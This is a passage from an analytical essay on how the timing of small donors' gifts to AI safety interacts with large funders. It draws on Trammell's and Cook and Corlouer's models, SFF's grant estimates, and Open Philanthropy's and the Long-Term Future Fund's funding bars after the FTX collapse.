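Most of this no longer holds if there is a serious chance that money will soon stop being useful. A 5 percent chance of that each year would add 5 percentage points to both discount rates. The small donor's wait would fall from 184 years to 75, but by then there would be only about a 2 percent chance that the money could still help. Waiting is still optimal under the formula because it makes two assumptions that are unreasonable for AI safety: that a year with no spending is infinitely bad, and that no new donors will ever appear.

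Trammell himself made an exception for AI. In the interview *How becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), he agreed that anyone who expects transformative AI soon has a brief opportunity to spend and should take it. He thought the choice becomes ambiguous again if transformative AI is more than a decade away. He also said that individuals should save everything if they think the community is spending too fast, and spend everything if they think it is spending too slowly.

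AI safety donors who disagree about timing often share the same values and differ about facts. Tristan Cook, who has modelled AI safety spending, lists the relevant beliefs in *Being specific about empirical beliefs that push for more patience*. A donor has reason to be more patient than the large funders if the donor thinks that AI will arrive later than those funders expect, that better opportunities will appear shortly before it does, or that the funders' capital isn't secure. A donor who agrees with a large funder about all of these, and thinks the funder is spending at the rate those beliefs imply, has no reason to choose a different schedule.

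Small donors who disagree about when to give can also trade. In Cook's example, Bob wants to save and Alice wants the money spent now, so for some years Bob gives to whatever Alice chooses, and afterwards Alice gives or saves as Bob prefers. Bob must trust Alice for years, and if AI arrives as soon as she expects, her payments may come too late to be useful.

### When the small donor is the impatient one

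Many small donors in AI safety have instead complained that the large funders spent too slowly. Such donors do badly in Trammell's model.

If the funder again has $1 billion and a 5 percent discount rate, and a donor with $1 million has a rate of 20 percent, the same formula gives T = 0.02 years, with the donor now as the impatient party. The donor pays for the whole field for the first week, and then the funder takes over. Total spending over the first year rises from $50 million to about $50.05 million, the same increase of 5 cents per dollar donated as in the neutrality result. The remaining $950,000 or so of the donor's $1 million in effect goes into the funder's savings.

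A foundation can respond to someone else's gift by trimming a few grants, which delays as much spending as closing for a week would. This happens only if the funder is spending slowly by choice, notices or expects the gift, and funds enough of the same work to have something to cut. Good Ventures met the last condition for malaria nets in 2015, but not for most small AI projects.

A funder that spends slowly because it can't find or assess enough grants would already be spending more if it could, so it has no reason to respond to a donor's gift by saving more of its own money. It may still do so by accident if the gift goes to one of the few projects its staff have already approved.

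### Cook and Corlouer's model of the whole community

None of this settles how fast the community as a whole should spend. In 2022 Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a model to estimate the best spending rate for reducing risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They assumed one funder controlled all the money for reducing AI risk, and looked for the spending schedule that would maximise the chance that AGI goes well.

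The model follows three stocks over time. M is money, R is research (including skilled researchers as well as knowledge), and I is influence over how companies and governments develop AI. With Cook and Corlouer's best guesses for most of the constants, the stocks change as follows:

dM/dt = rM − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = c(t) × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

Here x_R and x_I are the yearly spending on research and influence. The exponents give both kinds of spending diminishing returns, which favours spreading the money over many years. Doubling research spending in a year adds only 23 percent to that year's new research, because 2^0.3 is 1.23, and doubling spending on influence adds only 15 percent. Research goes out of date at 3 percent a year, but influence fades at 25 percent, a half-life of under three years. Influence also gets more expensive as other groups compete for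 it, so the factor c(t) falls from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 in 2022 and eventually to 0.02.

Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness. The chance of success if AGI arrives in year t, Q(t), is an S-shaped function of preparedness, so extra work helps little at first, then a lot, then little again. If p(t) is the probability density for AGI arriving at time t, the funder maximises

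∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

where the 2 percent discount covers other catastrophes and anything else that would make the work useless. Putting more of p(t) in the near future favours spending now. Cook and Corlouer assumed that unspent money would grow by 20 percent a year at first, falling gradually to 8.5. When they assumed slower growth, the best schedule spent a smaller share of capital each year, though still more than the community was spending.

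Their best schedules had these average spending rates for 2022–2030, as a share of capital per year:

| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | about 25% | about 30% | about 35% |
| 2040 | about 18% | about 12% | about 8% |
| 2050 | about 15% | about 10% | about 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was spending at most 3 percent a year. Compared with spending 4 percent a year forever, the better schedule gained 39 percent with a 2030 median and medium difficulty, but under 2 percent with a 2050 median and hard difficulty. When Cook varied nearly all the inputs at random, the fixed rate that did well across all of them was only 4 to 6 percent. The case for spending somewhat faster therefore depended much less on the inputs than the case for spending 30 percent.

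These figures date from 2022. The starting capital of $4 billion was a guess at AI safety's share of a pool of wealth, and over half of that pool belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November. The medians of 2030, 2040 and 2050 were illustrative, and users of the model could enter their own forecasts. Spending has also changed since then. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field building in 2024, and has given substantially more since.

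Trammell thought the model was roughly the right approach for anyone who controlled the entire budget, but that its mistakes made the numbers unreliable. One mistake was that the value of last-minute spending seemed to depend on whether the user measured money in dollars or millions of dollars. Cook replied that the main results assumed no last-minute spending. Another reader doubted that there were enough good projects to absorb so much money. This objection is harder to answer, because in the model the supply of projects never runs out and only gradually gets worse. Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that funders seemed short of people to vet grants and of projects that could grow.

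### Does advice to the community apply to one donor?

Small donors should use the table only to see whether the community's best spending rate is above or below its actual rate, and shouldn't copy the percentages. Suppose the best rate is 12 percent of $4 billion, or $480 million a year, and the community is spending 3 percent, or $120 million. A donor with $100,000 who copied the 12 percent rate would give $12,000 this year and save the rest. But the shortfall is $360 million, so giving the whole $100,000 would barely reduce it. If the donor's first dollar does more good spent now than saved, so does the last, which is why Trammell's rule is all or nothing.

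Using the donor's own savings as the starting capital would be worse. In the model, a much poorer funder saves for longer to reach the steep part of the S-curve. A small donor doesn't have to reach it alone, because the field's existing research and influence count too.

Even when the community is spending too slowly, the advice to give now applies to an individual donor only if the gift adds to total spending. Cook and Corlouer's model has a single funder, so it doesn't include funders reacting to each other. If a large funder is spending slowly by choice and adjusts its grants in response to the donor's gift, the donor gets little of the benefit of spending sooner.

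In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that most philanthropic money should be saved until AI is rapidly improving itself. By then, investments might have grown 10 to 100 times, and AI workers could remove the hiring problems that keep organisations from growing. He thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. One likely reason is that someone giving $20,000 can already find a group able to use it well, so the hiring problems hardly affect them.

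*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence*, written at the funding platform Manifund, disputes the advice even for large donors. MacAskill estimated that such a donor might want to give 5 percent of their budget before the end of 2029, and the reply argues for 30 to 50 percent. Many future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so their money will grow as fast as anyone's. In the reply's example, a donor could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all philanthropic funding, or wait until the $1 billion has grown to $10 billion and provide 1 percent of a trillion dollars a year. If impact depends on a donor's share of the total, waiting is a bad mistake. The figures are invented, and impact won't be exactly proportional to share, but the example covers a case that Trammell's model leaves out. In that model, a patient donor gains because the other funders' money runs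 out first, whereas an AI safety donor who waits is more likely to be joined by much richer newcomers.

### If the large funder has already chosen the best years

There is a general argument that small donors gain nothing by timing their gifts. If Open Philanthropy had thought in 2025 that its marginal AI safety grants that year did more good than those it would make in 2029, it should have shifted spending from 2029 to 2025. This would have lowered the value of marginal grants in 2025 and raised it in 2029 until the two were equal, after allowing for investment returns. A small donor would then do as much good by giving in either year, unless they knew something the funder didn't.

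The usual reply is that a funder short of staff can't bring its spending forward, as Open Philanthropy found in 2023 and 2024. It may know that this year's unfunded projects are better than next year's but have nobody to investigate them. Defenders of the argument answer that the funder can also spend money on hiring. If it planned well, it would have hired enough people to keep the value of its grants equal across years, so anyone who expects that value to fall is implying that it planned badly.

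A two-year example helps test this. A funder has $200 million, savings earn nothing, and the next dollar in any year does 100/x units of good, where x is that year's total spending in millions of dollars. A small donor has $1 million. The last two columns show how much good that $1 million does, in millions of units.

| | Funder's plan ($ million) | Gift in year 1 | Gift in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
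| Funder can move money freely | 100, then 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Funder short of staff, gift adds to the total | 50, then 150 | 1.98 | 0.66 |
| Funder short of staff, gift replaces its money | 50, then 150 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

With enough staff, the funder spreads any gift evenly across both years, so timing has no effect. If staff can handle only $50 million of grants in year 1, a gift that adds to the total does three times as much good in year 1 as in year 2. The donor would have to triple their money in a year to make waiting worthwhile. But if the gift goes to a project the staff had already approved, and they have no time to investigate another, the funder saves its own money for year 2 and giving early has no advantage.

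The donor also has to choose well, because someone whose choices are only a third as good as the staff's would do about the same by waiting and following the funder's recommendations in year 2. That standard is fairly easy to meet for a donor who knows a research group personally, but hard for one choosing from a list of names.

Hiring enough grantmakers to move $1 million of grants from year 2 to year 1 would gain 1.33 million units. At the year 2 value of 0.67 units per dollar, the funder should be willing to pay up to $2 million in extra staff costs for that gain. If it doesn't, either it is making a mistake or no amount of money will produce good grantmakers in time. The second explanation is quite believable, since new staff need months to learn the field and experienced staff have to train them. Under that explanation, the small donor needs evidence that the shortage of grantmakers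 is real and will ease, but doesn't need to think they are wiser than the funder.

Early gifts can also make later grants better, an effect the example leaves out. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, jefftk considered drawing on savings to give more in December 2025, because employees of the AI company Anthropic might soon donate billions of dollars and organisations would need time to grow before they could use the money. *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) gives an example from Manifund's own grants. The research group Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, and in June 2026 it announced that it was merging into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Crediting Timaeus with a fifth of that grant gives $32 million, or 53 times the amount it raised in 2023.

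That return is in money raised, not good done, and Manifund chose the example after seeing how it turned out. If one grant in 53 did this well and the rest brought in nothing, the average dollar given in 2023 would have brought in one dollar.

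## Jaan Tallinn's ether pledge and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's estimates

The models above assume that a small donor knows how much the large funder will spend. In practice the donor must rely on what the funder announces. For Tallinn's giving, the announcements have been a 2020 to 2024 pledge linked to the price of ether (a cryptocurrency) and the estimates SFF publishes before each grant round of how much the round will distribute.

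### The pledge

Tallinn pledged in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020) that his "endpoint grants" in each of the five years would be worth at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether. An endpoint grant goes to whoever does the work rather than to a fund that passes the money on.

In 2021 the lowest price of ether was $718.11, so Tallinn had committed to give 20,000 × $718.11, or $14.4 million. He gave $22 million. About $1.9 million of this went to funds that make their own grants and so perhaps shouldn't count in full, but he was well over the commitment even without it. In 2024 the lowest price was $2,100, so he had committed to give $42 million. He gave $51 million, plus $2 million for administration and software, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025).

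Someone who held 20,000 ether could have kept this pledge by selling the ether on any day of the year, however far the price fell. The pledge was less useful to other donors, because nobody can know a year's lowest price until the year is over. Suppose ether's lowest price through the end of June was $2,500, which would put the commitment at $50 million. A later rise in the price could not increase that amount, but a fall to $1,000 in December would cut it to $20 million. Other donors therefore could not rely on the mid-year figure as a minimum, since it was the most that Tallinn could end up owing.

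Tallinn published each year's actual totals the following April or May, so a donor who gave in December 2021 had to wait until the end of April to learn how much Tallinn had given that year. Even a donor who knew the exact floor and used it as an estimate would have underestimated Tallinn's giving by about 35 percent in 2021 and 18 percent in 2024.

### After the pledge ended

Tallinn announced no new multi-year pledge when he reported the 2024 results. He had already given over $4 million in the first quarter of 2025 and had promised at least $10 million to SFF's 2025 round. A reader asked whether he had a plan for giving the rest away, given when he expects very powerful AI to arrive. Tallinn (2025) answered that he had "no plan" because his timelines were quite uncertain, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it wasn't at all obvious what to spend it on.

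A small donor can't derive a spending schedule from that, but it suggests that Tallinn would not necessarily spend much faster if he became convinced time was short, since he would still have to find things worth funding.

He has since made a narrower commitment. Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company behind SFF's grant software, is offering a prize for starting independently supervised inspections in which frontier AI companies check one another's security before they deploy new systems. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million, plus $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to another $5 million. If the others give $10 million, the prize reaches its maximum of $20 million. Donors can know his minimum contribution in advance, but it covers only one project and doesn't indicate how much he will give to others.

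Some newer arrangements give donors even less information to plan with. On Lightcone Commons, a joint funding platform that uses technology developed for SFF's rounds, funders commit nothing in advance and can leave at any time, though participants can simulate how the others would distribute their money.

### Estimates and results since 2019

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) estimates are easier to use than the pledge was, because donors can read them months before SFF makes the grants. The fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives the estimate and the result for every round up to 2024. The table adds the 2025 round and the 2026 Main Round, and its last column shows the total divided by the midpoint of the estimate range.

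| Round | Estimate ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Total ÷ middle of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, fourth quarter | 1–2 | 2.01 | 1.3 |
| 2020, first half | 0.8–1.5 | 1.82 | 1.6 |
| 2020, second half | 2.5–3 | 3.63 | 1.3 |
| 2021, first half | 9–10 | 9.76 | 1.0 |
| 2021, second half | 8–12 | 9.61 | 1.0 |
| 2022, first half | 5–10 | 8.06 | 1.1 |
| 2022, second half | 8 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 2023, first half | 10 | 21 | 2.1 |
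| 2023, second half | 9–21 | 21.29 | 1.4 |
| 2024 | 5–15 | 19.86 | 2.0 |
| 2024, hardware safeguards | 1–4 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| 2025 | 10–20 | 34.92 | 2.3 |
| 2026, Main Round | 14–28 | 63.64 | 3.0 |

Ten of the thirteen totals were above their estimated ranges, and the other three were within them. Even in 2022, when markets fell, both rounds met their estimates, and the annual total dropped only from $19.4 million to $18.1 million.

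The second round of 2023 is weaker evidence than its total suggests. The total includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with its own evaluators, which Tallinn asked SFF to include in the announcement. It also includes $2.51 million that was paid out before the round finished and exceeded what the evaluators went on to recommend. Without these amounts, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) recommended $9.16 million, just above the $9 million at the bottom of the range.

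In 2025, SFF recommended $34.33 million, and another $0.59 million had already gone to groups whose early grants turned out larger than their final recommendations. About $9.7 million of the recommendations were matching pledges, which groups receive only if other donors give too. That leaves about $25 million without this condition, still above the estimate's upper end of $20 million.

For 2026, SFF estimated a total of $20–40 million, with $14–28 million for the Main Round and $2–4 million for each of three theme rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. SFF planned to announce the theme rounds' results by the end of November. The Main Round alone has already exceeded the total estimate for all four rounds.

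But much of the money in the Main Round wasn't Tallinn's. The application announcement had named him as the funder, though most of the grants also list Moskovitz, with a separate amount for each man. The listed grants add up to about $34 million from Tallinn, including about $9 million of matching pledges, and about $29 million from Moskovitz. Tallinn's total was therefore almost the same as in 2025, and Moskovitz's money accounts for nearly all of the growth. A donor who had predicted Tallinn's spending correctly but didn't expect Moskovitz to contribute would have underestimated the round by nearly half.

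SFF's rounds don't capture all of Tallinn's giving either. In 2021 they distributed $19.4 million, close to the $22 million he gave that year. In 2024 they distributed $24 million, less than half of his $51 million. One reason for the gap is that SFF set up a committee that year to make grants without applications. The comparison is rough, since other funders have sometimes paid for part of a round and some grants go out the following year.

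### Why the totals come out high

SFF publishes its estimate before it has all the applications. The evaluators then spend several months comparing applications before Tallinn decides on the grants. The total therefore depends on what he and the evaluators think of applications that nobody had read when SFF made the estimate. If they find more good projects than they expected, he can fund more.

SFF also has a reason to estimate low, because groups that plan around $20 million and get $10 million have to lay people off, while nobody complains about getting more than expected. SFF hasn't given this as its reason, but it would explain why nearly all its errors are underestimates.

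The estimates for parts of a round have been much less reliable than those for the whole. In 2025 SFF had separate panels for projects on fairness and on freedom, and expected each to recommend $2–4 million. The fairness panel recommended $1.8 million and the freedom panel $13.99 million. But according to SFF, applications aimed only at freedom got just $1.11 million, because panels could recommend any applicant and often chose ones outside their theme. A donor interested in one kind of project would have learned almost nothing from the estimates.

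The same is true of individual groups. The recommendation for SecureDNA, which works on screening orders for synthetic DNA, fell from $1.5 million in 2025 to $692,000 in 2026, although the total rose by 82 percent. Lightcone Infrastructure's recommendation rose from $1.3 million to nearly $3.7 million. The evaluators change every round, and SFF tells applicants not to treat past funding as a sign of future funding.

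### What a donor can find out, and when

SFF accepts applications all year and moves late ones to the next round. In 2026 the Main Round had the following calendar.

| Time | What happens | What a small donor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 22 April | Groups apply | The estimate and Tallinn's priorities |
| Up to 6 May | "Speculators" approve early grants that guarantee a place in the round | Whether a group has a place, if it is willing to tell |
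| May to September | Evaluators compare applications | Very little |
| September (planned) | SFF announces recommendations | The amount for each group, and how much of it depends on matching |
| By the end of December | Groups receive the money | |

Speculation grants began in early 2022. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that Tallinn had given him $200,000 to distribute to charities more or less as he saw fit. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the speculators who distribute the money. By the time SFF announced its 2025 recommendations, speculators had already granted about $6.7 million, nearly a fifth of the round's total.

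SFF subtracts these early grants from the amount the evaluators later recommend. SecureBio, for example, had already received $20,000 when the evaluators recommended $754,000 in 2025, so it was due another $734,000. If the early grant is larger than the recommendation, the group keeps all of it. The Secure AI Project had received $520,000, and the evaluators recommended $383,000. A speculation grant therefore gives a group money sooner, but increases its total only if the evaluators recommend less than the group has already received.

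An outside gift during the round may work in much the same way. In 2023 SFF waited for Lightspeed's decisions and took them into account, so that groups that had applied to both wouldn't receive too much. If an applicant reports a $200,000 gift in June, the evaluators will probably see less value in giving it more money and recommend a smaller grant. They may never hear of a $2,000 gift, or may ignore it if they do. For the larger donor, q could be close to 1 for a group that SFF was going to fund generously, and donors can't tell which groups those are until the announcement.

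By early May, though, a gift to a group that applied and has no speculation grant is unlikely to replace money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) that year. An evaluator can still add the group to the round, but SFF describes this as rare. The speculators may, however, have turned the group down for good reasons. A place in the round is much weaker evidence that a gift would replace SFF's money, since it doesn't show how much a group will get.

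After the announcement, a gift can no longer reduce that round's grant, though it might affect the group's next application. The donor also knows which groups got less than they needed, and SFF has published lists of further opportunities for other donors. So a small donor can learn a lot by waiting a few months to give to a group that is already in the round and can manage without the gift until autumn. This delay is much shorter than those in Trammell's model, and investment returns hardly matter. But a group that will run out of money in July needs the gift in June, whatever SFF decides later.

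### A floor, and a poor forecast

No SFF total has so far fallen below the low end of its estimate, and in 2025 the low end equaled the amount Tallinn had promised. But the estimate as a whole isn't a commitment, and all thirteen results come from seven years in which Tallinn stayed rich and willing to give. If Chen is right to suspect that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends heavily on AI companies, a crash in those companies' value could produce the first total below the range.

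The estimate has been a poor forecast, and correcting it for past errors doesn't help much. At the start of 2025, the typical round had totaled 1.3 times the midpoint of its estimate, which would have pointed to about $20 million. The previous year's main round had totaled twice its midpoint, and using that ratio would have given $30 million, closer to the actual $34.9 million but still too low. A year later, applying the 2025 ratio to the new Main Round estimate would have given $49 million, but the actual total was $63.6 million.

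For each main round since the second half of 2023, a donor would have predicted the total more accurately from the previous main round's total than from the middle of SFF's estimate. Estimates have been most useful when they rose sharply. In early 2021, after a round of $3.6 million, SFF estimated $9–10 million and then distributed $9.8 million.

SFF distributed $19.86 million in its main round of 2024. A donor in the spring of 2025 who expected $15 million, the midpoint of the $10–20 million estimate, would have predicted a fall of about a quarter, but the total rose by 76 percent.

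How much the mistake reduces the good done depends on where the money goes. Suppose the evaluators rank the applicants from best to worst, and the next dollar does 15/x units of good once SFF has given x million dollars. The donor expects SFF to stop at $15 million, so the donor gives to the best project beyond that point, where a dollar should do 15/15 = 1 unit of good, and assumes that q is 0. But SFF goes on to give $34.92 million and would have funded that project anyway. If the evaluators take the gift into account and the round's total stays the same, the freed money goes to projects at the new cutoff, where a dollar does 15/34.92 = 0.43 units.

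If the donor's only other options were applicants that SFF was also going to fund, the mistake made no difference, because a gift to any of them would have done the same 0.43. But if the donor had passed over a group that was worth 0.8 and hadn't applied to SFF, the money did only a little over half the good it could have. A donor who expected SFF to exceed its estimate would have chosen the outside group.

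The mistake about the total did less harm to the donor's timing. Expecting a slow year is a reason to give now, and giving in 2025 was probably right, but because a dollar would do less in 2026. On the same curve, a dollar at the bottom of the 2026 list does 15/63.64 = 0.24 units. A donor who saw in the autumn of 2025 that SFF was spending fast, and waited in the hope of a slower year, would have needed an 82 percent return on investments to break even. The return needed was probably lower, because the curve assumes that the supply of good applicants didn't grow, and Tallinn has described SFF's funds as "getting ridiculously contested".

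## Open Philanthropy's pause and higher bar after the FTX collapse

SFF's total fell only slightly in 2022, but in November of that year another large funder, the Future Fund, disappeared within days. It was funded by Sam Bankman-Fried and other leaders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. When it launched in February, it planned to give at least $100 million in 2022 and thought it could in principle give up to $1 billion.

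In June the Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for AI worth about $20 million. Nearly half of the 262 were for less than $50,000, and many of these paid one person to study or do research for a few months. The fund had also given more than 100 people their own grantmaking budgets. Its staff would not otherwise have known about most of the projects these people chose.

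The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and Fortune (2022) reported their warning that the fund would be unable to honor many of the grants it had committed to. The money it was expected to give later was a much bigger loss. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), admitted that the organisation had "very wrongly" predicted that the Future Fund would eventually grant tens of billions of dollars. The collapse cut Open Philanthropy's estimate of future philanthropic money for global catastrophic risks, such as AI and pandemics, by more than half.

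### The pause

Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in the areas it called "longtermist" on the day the Future Fund's staff resigned. It judged these areas by their effect on the long-term future: AI risk, pandemic preparedness, and the growth of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good.

In his announcement, Karnofsky gave three reasons for raising the bar. Open Philanthropy would now have to consider many projects that FTX's money would have covered. Its capital had shrunk, partly because shares in Meta (formerly Facebook) had fallen. The number of people doing longtermist work was also growing, and so was Open Philanthropy's spending on them. Berger (2023) reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy's capital fell by almost half over 2022.

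During the pause, Open Philanthropy would still keep its existing promises, prevent damaging disruption to its core grantees, and make urgent grants that looked very likely to clear any new bar, especially small ones. Applications stayed open, but staff mostly stopped evaluating them. Karnofsky expected the pause to last about a month, but it lasted six or seven weeks, until around the end of December.

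That December, small donors knew that Open Philanthropy's bar would rise but not by how much. Karnofsky said the change might affect many projects or relatively few, and that Open Philanthropy would probably, within three months, fund many of the groups it was asking to wait. A gift to one of those groups mostly helped it get through the wait. The Future Fund had published many of its grants, so donors could look up who might have lost money, but Open Philanthropy soon opened a programme for those grantees too. Donors who couldn't judge the groups personally lost little by waiting for the new bar, but anyone who knew a good researcher with a few weeks' money left had a strong reason to give at once.

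### How Open Philanthropy set the new bar

Karnofsky explained the method at the end of January 2023 in Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. The heads of the grantmaking teams ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX-associated funders had made. They ranked one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They sometimes split a large grant, because its first million dollars might do much more good than its second. Karnofsky merged the lists and divided the grants into tiers, with the best in tier 1.

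He then worked out how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its longtermist capital was to last 20 to 50 years. If investments earn a return r after inflation, the share of the starting capital that a funder can spend each year for n years is

r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

With a 5 percent return this is about 8 percent for 20 years and 5.5 percent for 50. Karnofsky assumed that longtermist work would get 30 to 50 percent of all Open Philanthropy's money, which he considered conservative. (It had received about 30 percent until then.)

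The staff compared the cost of several possible bars and, with "a heavy dose of intuition", agreed to fund everything in tier 4 or better. They would also fund tier 5 grants under some conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. About 40 percent of the dollars in Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from the previous 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70 percent would have reached tier 5. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55 percent would have qualified under the new rules.

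Open Philanthropy's grant to buy Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford, would not have met the higher bar. According to Berger, it was approved when FTX's huge commitments made money look plentiful. He saw nothing wrong with having made some grants that looked worse once expected funding had halved, but he regretted this one because it harmed other people's reputations.

Karnofsky expected longtermist funding to stay level or rise despite the higher bar, because so many more good projects now had no other funder. If spending stays level and only 55 percent of the old grants still qualify, the remaining 45 percent of the money must go to other projects. Assuming these are about as good on average as the old ones, the pool of projects had grown to 1 ÷ 0.55 times its earlier size, an increase of about 80 percent. The bar rose because this pool grew faster than the budget. A small donor who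 looked only at Open Philanthropy's total spending would have missed the higher bar.

Open Philanthropy did not publish the ranking. Some readers asked for it so that other funders could see what Open Philanthropy was leaving out, and people from several grantees offered to let it publish their tiers. Other readers thought the public would treat one grant's tier as a judgment of the whole organisation. A donor could still ask a group what Open Philanthropy had decided about its renewal. Open Philanthropy expected to end support for more groups than usual but to give them time to plan, so funding gaps would probably keep appearing through 2023.

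### A bar based on a budget

In theory, Karnofsky would have preferred to fund any grant that he expected to do more good than the last dollar Open Philanthropy would spend, as in 2016. He had tried to calculate this and had seen others try, but he didn't trust any of the results enough to act on them. Open Philanthropy instead chose a bar that led to a reasonable spending rate.

That rate was cautious. Karnofsky wrote that spending could roughly double before it was on pace to use up the capital in 20 years. At the 5 percent return in his example, that pace would be 8 percent a year. Half of that is about 4 percent, less than the return, so the capital would have kept growing. He wanted room for spending to rise as more good projects appeared.

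Open Philanthropy therefore had no reliable way to check that its grants were equally valuable across years, which the general argument against timing small gifts assumes. A donor who expected transformative AI within ten years had reason to think that a budget designed to last at least 20 was leaving good projects unfunded. A reader made this complaint in the comments when Open Philanthropy announced its 2024 plans, estimating that it was spending at most $150 million a year on AI risk, less than 1 percent of a fortune of over $20 billion. An employee replied that the main limit was a shortage of staff.

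The budget method also makes the bar look easier to predict than it is. Open Philanthropy kept the higher bar even after recovering about half of its losses by March 2024, when a donor might have expected it to lower the bar again. It planned to roughly double its spending on global catastrophic risks over the next few years if it could find enough grants that met the bar. Berger estimated that the set of projects above the bar had been growing by about 50 percent a year, though perhaps more slowly recently. At that rate the set would double in 1.7 years, so spending could double without changing the bar. If growth stopped, Open Philanthropy would have to lower the bar or move the money to other work, and it hadn't decided which.

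As long as the supply of good projects kept pace, the announced doubling gave small donors no reason to hurry.

### What a higher bar does for a small gift

Where Open Philanthropy has no better data, it assumes that halving the money available doubles the value of the next dollar. Suppose the best unfunded project was worth V = 1 per dollar during the boom, with L = 1 and q = 0.5, so E was 1. If V and L then double to 2 and q falls to 0.2, E rises to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.

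The fall in q makes no difference in this example because V and L rose together. They should rise together if the loss is permanent, since money that a large funder saves for later will also face less competition. A permanent loss also makes gifts more valuable in every later year, so it's a reason to give more but not necessarily sooner. Giving in 2023 was better than waiting only if some of the damage was temporary, for example because researchers would leave the field before new funders arrived.

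A large funder's high bar also doesn't stop other donations from replacing its money when it has already chosen to support a project. In the comments on Open Philanthropy's 2024 plans, a reader passed on an anonymous applicant's account of a case from the winter of 2022–2023. The group received $200,000 through SFF's speculation grants while Open Philanthropy was considering its application. Open Philanthropy then agreed to fund the lower of the group's proposed budgets minus $200,000, so the SFF money replaced Open Philanthropy's dollar for dollar.

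The applicant regretted not explaining that SFF's money could also pay for other work. A donor in SFF's position could have avoided the substitution by waiting for Open Philanthropy's decision and then paying for something in the higher budget. An Open Philanthropy employee said that once Open Philanthropy has agreed to fund a project, it generally isn't good to reduce the grant by the full amount of another funder's gift, but in this case SFF's gift came before the agreement.

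### The Long-Term Future Fund's shortfall

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) collects donations from anyone and makes small grants, mostly to individuals and new projects and often for AI safety. It is one of four funds run by EA Funds. In the year to March 2023, it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, averaging about $35,000. Many applicants were the kind of people the Future Fund had supported.

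The fund's managers score each application from −5 to +5 and approve it if the average score is high enough. Before November 2022, the threshold could be as low as 2.0. It then rose to 2.5, and by August 2023 it was 2.9, because applications had become better and more numerous while donations had fallen.

That month Linch (2023), one of the managers, published an appeal with the calculation behind it. The LTFF wanted to grant $1 million a month for six months and needed another $200,000 for running costs, for a total of $6.2 million. It expected about $700,000 from individuals. Open Philanthropy had offered to add $2 for every $1 they gave, which would bring the expected funding to $2.1 million and leave a shortfall of $4.1 million.

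The Long-Term Future Fund also published fictional examples of what it would support at different levels of income. The managers based them on real applications that they picked at random from each level.

| Raised over six months | Threshold | A grant that becomes possible at this level |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | | A year's stipend for a highly recommended computer science PhD to study how advanced models fail ($55,000) |
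| $1 million | | A year's stipend for a machine learning PhD to develop a new way of interpreting AI models ($120,000) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months' support for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher ($75,000) |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year's grant to a computer science PhD whose earlier grant had produced little, to try another kind of research ($85,000) |
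| $10 million | Lower than ever before | Travel for a student to present a paper that the managers don't think is particularly useful ($2,000) |

The threshold of 2.9 fell between the $1 million and $5 million levels. A donor who gave during the boom therefore funded grants like the one in the $7.5 million row, while a donation in August 2023 funded something better than the master's graduate. It is hard to say how much better, because the managers mainly score how likely a grant is to deserve funding. A grant that scores 2.9 doesn't necessarily do 45 percent more good than one that scores 2.0.

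A donor also can't assume that q was zero. Linch listed some of the best grants that EA Funds had made and thought there was a fairly high probability that any particular one would otherwise have been funded elsewhere in some form. Grants just below the threshold probably had fewer other sources of funding, since other funders had raised their bars too.

### Open Philanthropy's match

Open Philanthropy had supplied about 40 percent of the LTFF's money in 2022 and 84 percent of the EA Infrastructure Fund's, which supports projects that build the effective altruism community. It gave this money through fixed grants, such as the $3.37 million for regranting and running costs listed in Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (May 2023)* (2023). If small donors gave more, Open Philanthropy could make its next grant smaller.

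In August 2023, Open Philanthropy switched to matching. Until the end of January 2024, it would give each of the two funds $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million per fund. A fund had to raise $1.75 million to receive the full amount. Gifts from very large funders didn't count, because Open Philanthropy wanted the funds to depend less on a few rich donors.

Open Philanthropy would probably spend any unclaimed money on its other longtermist grants. A gift that really draws out the match is therefore worth

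E = V + 2(V − L)

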